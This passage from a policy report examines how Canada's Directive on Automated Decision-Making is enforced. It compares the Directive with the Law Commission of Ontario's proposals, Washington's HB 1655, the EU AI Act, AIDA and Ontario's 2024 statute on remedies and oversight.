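The third review counted five published AIAs. By August 2024 there were 22, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The total has grown since. In August 2025, for example, the immigration department published an AIA for facial recognition in the passport program.

These are small numbers beside the register's 409 entries, but the comparison does not give a compliance rate. Many registered systems are research projects or office tools that need no AIA. An internal tool is not necessarily exempt, though, because it can influence decisions about the public even if only officers use it. Measuring compliance would require knowing how many systems in production contribute to administrative decisions, and the register does not sort its entries that way. TBS evidently saw room for improvement, since one aim of the fourth review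 was to "increase and verify" compliance.

There is little independent evidence on the quality of AIAs. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the AIA for a system that the immigration department uses to sort overseas applications for temporary resident visas by risk level. The study also analysed the system's peer review by the National Research Council, a federal body, then compared both documents with discussions among visa applicants on Reddit.

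The documents emphasised transparency, procedural safeguards and limited effects, but applicants were comparing cases with one another to work out how the department made its decisions. The study also found that long waits and uncertainty had serious consequences for applicants that the AIA did not adequately capture. This omission is significant because a triage system is meant to determine how applications move through the queue. A department that considers only the final decision can conclude that such a tool has little effect, because an officer still makes that decision.

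The study cannot show how common these problems are. It covers a single AIA, and people who post on Reddit about their visas may be more frustrated or better informed than other applicants. They also discussed the whole visa process, so some of their confusion may have had nothing to do with the triage system. Since 2018, immigration officers have used another tool, Chinook, to condense applicants' files. Lawyers have complained that it leads to generic refusals, while the department maintains that it is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and does not make decisions. The Directive is not limited to AI, but Chinook may be exempt because it predates the April 2020 cut-off. An applicant who reads the triage system's AIA may therefore learn nothing about the other software an officer used on the same file.

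## Who can enforce the Directive?

If a federal department launches an automated system without the required peer review, the Treasury Board can impose consequences, but a client whose claim the system helped refuse cannot sue over the missing review. The LCO has objected to this since 2021, and this is the main reason it wants a statute.

### What a breach means for the person affected

Officials are accountable for a breach of the Directive only within the government. Thomas and colleagues quoted Teresa Scassa on the consequence: "Directives do not create actionable rights for individuals or organizations." The LCO called this a significant limit on the Directive's effectiveness.

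The Directive requires departments to tell clients about "any applicable recourse options that are available to them". If the law on a benefit allows an appeal to a tribunal, the department must mention it, but the Directive does not create an appeal where the law allows none. In the third review, Bitar and colleagues wrote that this rule "establishes a recourse mechanism", but the LCO's reading fits the wording better.

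Suppose a department launches a Level III system without a peer review, and an officer relies on its score when refusing a woman's disability benefit. The department has breached the Directive, and the assistant deputy minister may have to answer for it. The woman can use whatever appeal the benefit's statute provides, which will probably be about whether she qualifies. She cannot use the Directive to force the department to carry out the review or to claim compensation because it did not.

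### Courts and human rights tribunals

The woman could also ask the Federal Court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether an official acted lawfully, fairly and reasonably. Administrative law imposes these duties whether or not the Directive exists. The breach might still help her case, because Canadian courts sometimes treat a government's own guidelines as relevant to whether a decision was fair or reasonable. But a judge who agrees with her will usually send the file back for a new decision, and the department may keep using the system for everyone else. Thomas and colleagues listed questions still open in 2021, such as what it means to hear both sides when software has evaluated some of the evidence.

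A human rights complaint can lead to broader remedies. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Accountable AI* (2022), a report on government AI in Ontario, notes that the province's Human Rights Tribunal can order an organisation to correct systemic problems as well as compensate one person. The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal, which hears cases against federal departments, has a similar power. However, the person complaining has to show discrimination, so human rights law offers little help if a system is equally inaccurate for everyone, or if a department never published its Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

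The LCO considers lawsuits necessary but doubts that individual cases can correct faults in a whole system. Its main example is *Loomis*, an American case about a risk score that a court used in sentencing. According to Thomas and colleagues, a full challenge to the score could have raised all of these questions:

- whether the historical data behind the software were biased or unreliable;
- whether the software weighted its risk factors properly;
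- which communities bore the cost of its statistical errors;
- whether education or employment served as a proxy for race or gender.

They found it "inconceivable" that a defendant with a publicly funded lawyer, or none, could mount an effective challenge on such issues. Someone appealing a refused benefit is unlikely to be better able to do so. In *Accountable AI*, the LCO added that a "black box" system could make the necessary evidence impossible to obtain, and that only people with the most resources might be able to challenge many AI-based decisions.

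Some of the LCO's other examples, however, show that lawsuits can correct a systemic fault. Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS and the Dutch system SyRI all scanned large amounts of government data for irregularities in benefit records. All three faced legal challenges, and the governments eventually reformed or cancelled them. The Australian government settled a class action for more than a billion Australian dollars. But these were large cases on behalf of many people, and they came after the systems had done great harm.

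### How the government enforces its own rules

In the federal answer to the LCO, Bitar and colleagues said that departments do face consequences, and pointed to the Treasury Board's Framework for the Management of Compliance. Depending on the severity of the breach, these can range from training, education or closer collaboration to financial penalties for officials and the loss of some of an institution's authority to act.

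The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) had not taken any disciplinary action under the Directive when Bitar and colleagues wrote their report. This is only weak evidence that enforcement fails, because departments had published just five Algorithmic Impact Assessments by then, and training may be the right response to an honest mistake. But an outsider cannot tell whether there were no serious breaches or whether TBS did not find them. TBS also writes the rules, advises departments on them and oversees compliance, and the government's chief information officer, who works within TBS, can grant exemptions. TBS therefore knows the Directive well, but it is not independent of the government whose systems it oversees.

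The fourth review proposed keeping records of complaints and overrides, which would give TBS more to check, but the final amendments did not settle the LCO's objection. Four months later, in a submission to a federal consultation titled *National Sprint on Canada's AI Strategy* (2025), the LCO still faulted the Directive for not giving people a right to contest AI decisions.

Amending the Directive again could not fully meet this objection. The Treasury Board could order departments to set up better complaint procedures, but a new right to sue would normally need an Act of Parliament. The Directive also gives people no right to opt out of automated decisions. Bitar and colleagues cited European data protection law as a model for such a right, and wrote that a federal equivalent might need legislation.

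### Why use a directive at all?

A directive is easier to change than a statute, which is useful when the technology changes quickly. This advantage is limited, because the amendments from the first review took more than 18 months. Bitar and colleagues wrote that the federal AI landscape had changed significantly by the time TBS published them. Parliament can be even slower. The federal government introduced an AI bill in June 2022, and it died in January 2025 without passing.

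A directive can also be written for government alone. The Law Commission of Ontario counted this among the Directive's strengths in its 2021 comparison with the European proposal. The Directive could build on officials' existing duties under administrative law, whereas a general AI law must also suit companies that have no such duties. The Commission also praised the Directive for giving more weight to people's rights than to the growth of the AI market.

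The disadvantage is that the Treasury Board can remove a safeguard as easily as it can add one. For example, the Treasury Board Secretariat consulted the public on its proposal to drop the duty to release custom source code, but it did not need Parliament's agreement. Thomas and colleagues wanted legislation partly so that elected members would review such changes.

### A statute with softer rules beneath it

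The LCO does not want to replace the Directive with one very detailed law. It favours what it calls a "mixed model", which Thomas and colleagues set out as a preliminary framework with three layers:

- **General legislation** would define the systems it covers and set duties on disclosure, impact assessments, discrimination, fairness, privacy, audits and remedies.
- **Dedicated rules** would govern particular ministries, agencies, courts or kinds of legal proceeding.
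- **Standards, directives and best practices** would deal with matters such as procurement, data and methods of auditing.

Under this model, a federal statute could require departments to complete and publish an impact assessment, while the Directive would still set the questions and scoring. The Treasury Board could then revise questions quickly but could not abolish the assessment.

The LCO also wants independent oversight of individual systems and of the government's use of AI as a whole. Thomas and colleagues quoted the New Zealand Law Foundation's argument that affected individuals lack the knowledge, means and "wide-angle" perspective to hold these systems to account. An oversight body could compare thousands of decisions and act before anyone complained. In 2021, the LCO was unsure where to put such a body, because privacy and human rights commissions already do related work.

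### Washington, Europe and the federal AI bill

Thomas and colleagues preferred Washington State's House Bill 1655 to the Directive because the bill would have created legal rights. State agencies would have had to ensure that any decision made or informed by an automated system could be appealed, and that a person could reverse it. If the decision affected a legal right, duty or privilege, it would also have been subject to immediate suspension. Anyone injured by a material violation could have sued the agency and asked a court to restore a lost benefit or order the agency to comply.

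Under the bill, which the legislature never passed, the woman in the hypothetical disability case might have kept her benefit during the appeal if she was already receiving it. She could also have sued over a missing safeguard if the bill required it and its absence was a material violation that injured her. But almost every benefit decision affects a right or privilege, so a faulty system or a large number of appeals could have held up much of a program's work.

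The European Commission's 2021 proposal relied on national authorities, which could have fined a company up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for using AI in a prohibited way or breaking the rules on data. The maximum was €20 million or 4% for most other breaches, and €10 million or 2% for giving the authorities false or misleading information.

The Law Commission of Ontario approved of these fines but noted that the proposal had no liability rules for people harmed by AI. A regulator might have fined a company for selling a faulty benefits system, while a person refused benefits partly because of that system received nothing. Fines also deter governments less than they deter companies, because departments pay them with public money.

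The European Union adopted the law in 2024 with different maximum fines, ranging from 1% of turnover for misleading information to 7% for prohibited uses. Article 99 of the final Act leaves each member state to decide how far the fines apply to public bodies. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national authority under Article 85. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but neither article provides compensation.

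Canada's own bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), was mainly about business. *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Canada and Abroad* (2022), a summary by the law firm Fasken, says the bill would have regulated private-sector AI in interprovincial and international trade, with monetary penalties and new criminal offences. In March 2024, Thomas, the LCO's executive director, pointed out that AIDA would create an AI and Data Commissioner but give people harmed by AI no right to sue. It also left out most public-sector systems. He called the bill "shell" legislation because it left most details to regulations.

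In November 2023, the minister proposed substantial amendments to the bill, including seven classes of system that would automatically count as high-impact. Mondaq's *What's New with Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Canada and Abroad* noted that the bill was still in committee in 2024. It died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, which left the Directive's enforcement largely as it was.

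| | Directive | Washington bill | European proposal, 2021 | AIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government systems covered | Most federal departments | State agencies | Yes, with exceptions | Few |
| Main enforcer | TBS and departments | Courts and the state's chief privacy officer | National authorities | AI and Data Commissioner |
| Sanctions or orders | From training to financial penalties | Court orders, including restored benefits | Fines of up to 6% of turnover | Monetary penalties and criminal offences |
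| New right to sue for people harmed | No | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome | In force | Never passed | Adopted in 2024 with changes | Died in January 2025 |

### Ontario's 2024 statute

The LCO became more cautious about new legal rights after 2021. In *Accountable AI*, it recommended that Ontario put its AI rules in legislation and adopt a provincial version of the federal Directive. But it did not recommend a separate "right to contest" AI decisions, because too many legal, technical and operational questions remained. It prioritized regulation and reforms to human rights and administrative law. This position is compatible with its criticism of the Directive if the LCO's aim was to make existing appeals work better for AI cases, but it is less ambitious than the Washington bill.

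In 2024, Ontario's government introduced Bill 194, which dealt with cyber security and AI in the public sector. The part on AI had only three sections. It provided for public bodies to publish information about their use of AI, set up accountability frameworks and manage risks, but left most important decisions to regulations. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024) proposed specific wording to strengthen it.

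Some of that wording came almost directly from the federal Directive. The assistant deputy minister in charge of a program would be responsible for compliance, and public bodies would have to explain how a system's components work and how the system supports a decision. The LCO also proposed an AI Commissioner, chosen unanimously by a panel with one member from each recognised party. The Commissioner would report to the legislature instead of the government and would review the Act within two years. This settled where to put an oversight body, but the draft gave the Commissioner no specific power to investigate a system or stop its use.

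The LCO's wording on remedies had a similar gap. Public bodies would have had to notify people of "their right to contest" a decision that AI made or supported, but none of the ten recommendations would have created that right. A person with no existing appeal could therefore have received notice of a right they did not have. The LCO had found nearly the same fault in the Directive three years earlier.

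The legislature passed the bill in November 2024, and the AI provisions became part of the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act. The legislature did not adopt the LCO's main proposals. According to the commission's 2025 submission, the Act does not address AI in criminal justice and has no provisions on human rights, public registers, risk categories or impact assessments. Ontario's rules have the legal status that the federal Directive lacks, but the Directive's safeguards are much more detailed. In December 2024 the province also issued its own directive on the responsible use of AI, so it now has both a statute and a directive, as the LCO had recommended, though this does not prove that the LCO's advice led to either.

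### The 2025 submission to the federal government

In October 2025, the federal government held a 30-day consultation on a new national AI strategy. The Law Commission of Ontario asked it to commit to four things:

1. legislation on AI in the federal public sector;
2. action on AI in criminal justice, including police and court systems;
3. strategies to build human rights and procedural fairness into the design of AI systems;
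4. public consultations on which uses to prohibit or automatically treat as high-risk.

The proposed legislation would include independent oversight, audits, a duty to measure and correct bias, and remedies for challenging individual decisions and whole systems. These remedies go further than the LCO's position in 2022, although the submission does not specify whether people would appeal, complain to a regulator or sue.

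The LCO objects more to the Directive's legal status than to its contents. In its submission, it criticised the Directive for being "a government directive, not legislation", but called the Directive and the AIA leading examples of trustworthy AI tools. It asked Parliament to enact their principles, including mandatory disclosure, notice and explanations.

Deciding how much a statute should contain is harder. The LCO advised the federal government not to make the legislation too prescriptive, yet it had criticised Bill 194 for leaving too much to regulations. Its proposed amendments to that bill suggest a workable division, in which the statute would require impact assessments, public registers and risk management, and regulations would define the risk categories. The statute would still need clear rules on who can bring a challenge and what a court or regulator can order.

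The federal government launched its AI register a month later, but without the legislation the LCO wanted, which would have made registers mandatory. In June 2026, the government was still relying on the Directive for new AI pilots. The new agency, Digital Transformation Canada, could eventually take over enforcement from TBS, but that alone would not make enforcement independent of the government or give clients a right to sue.
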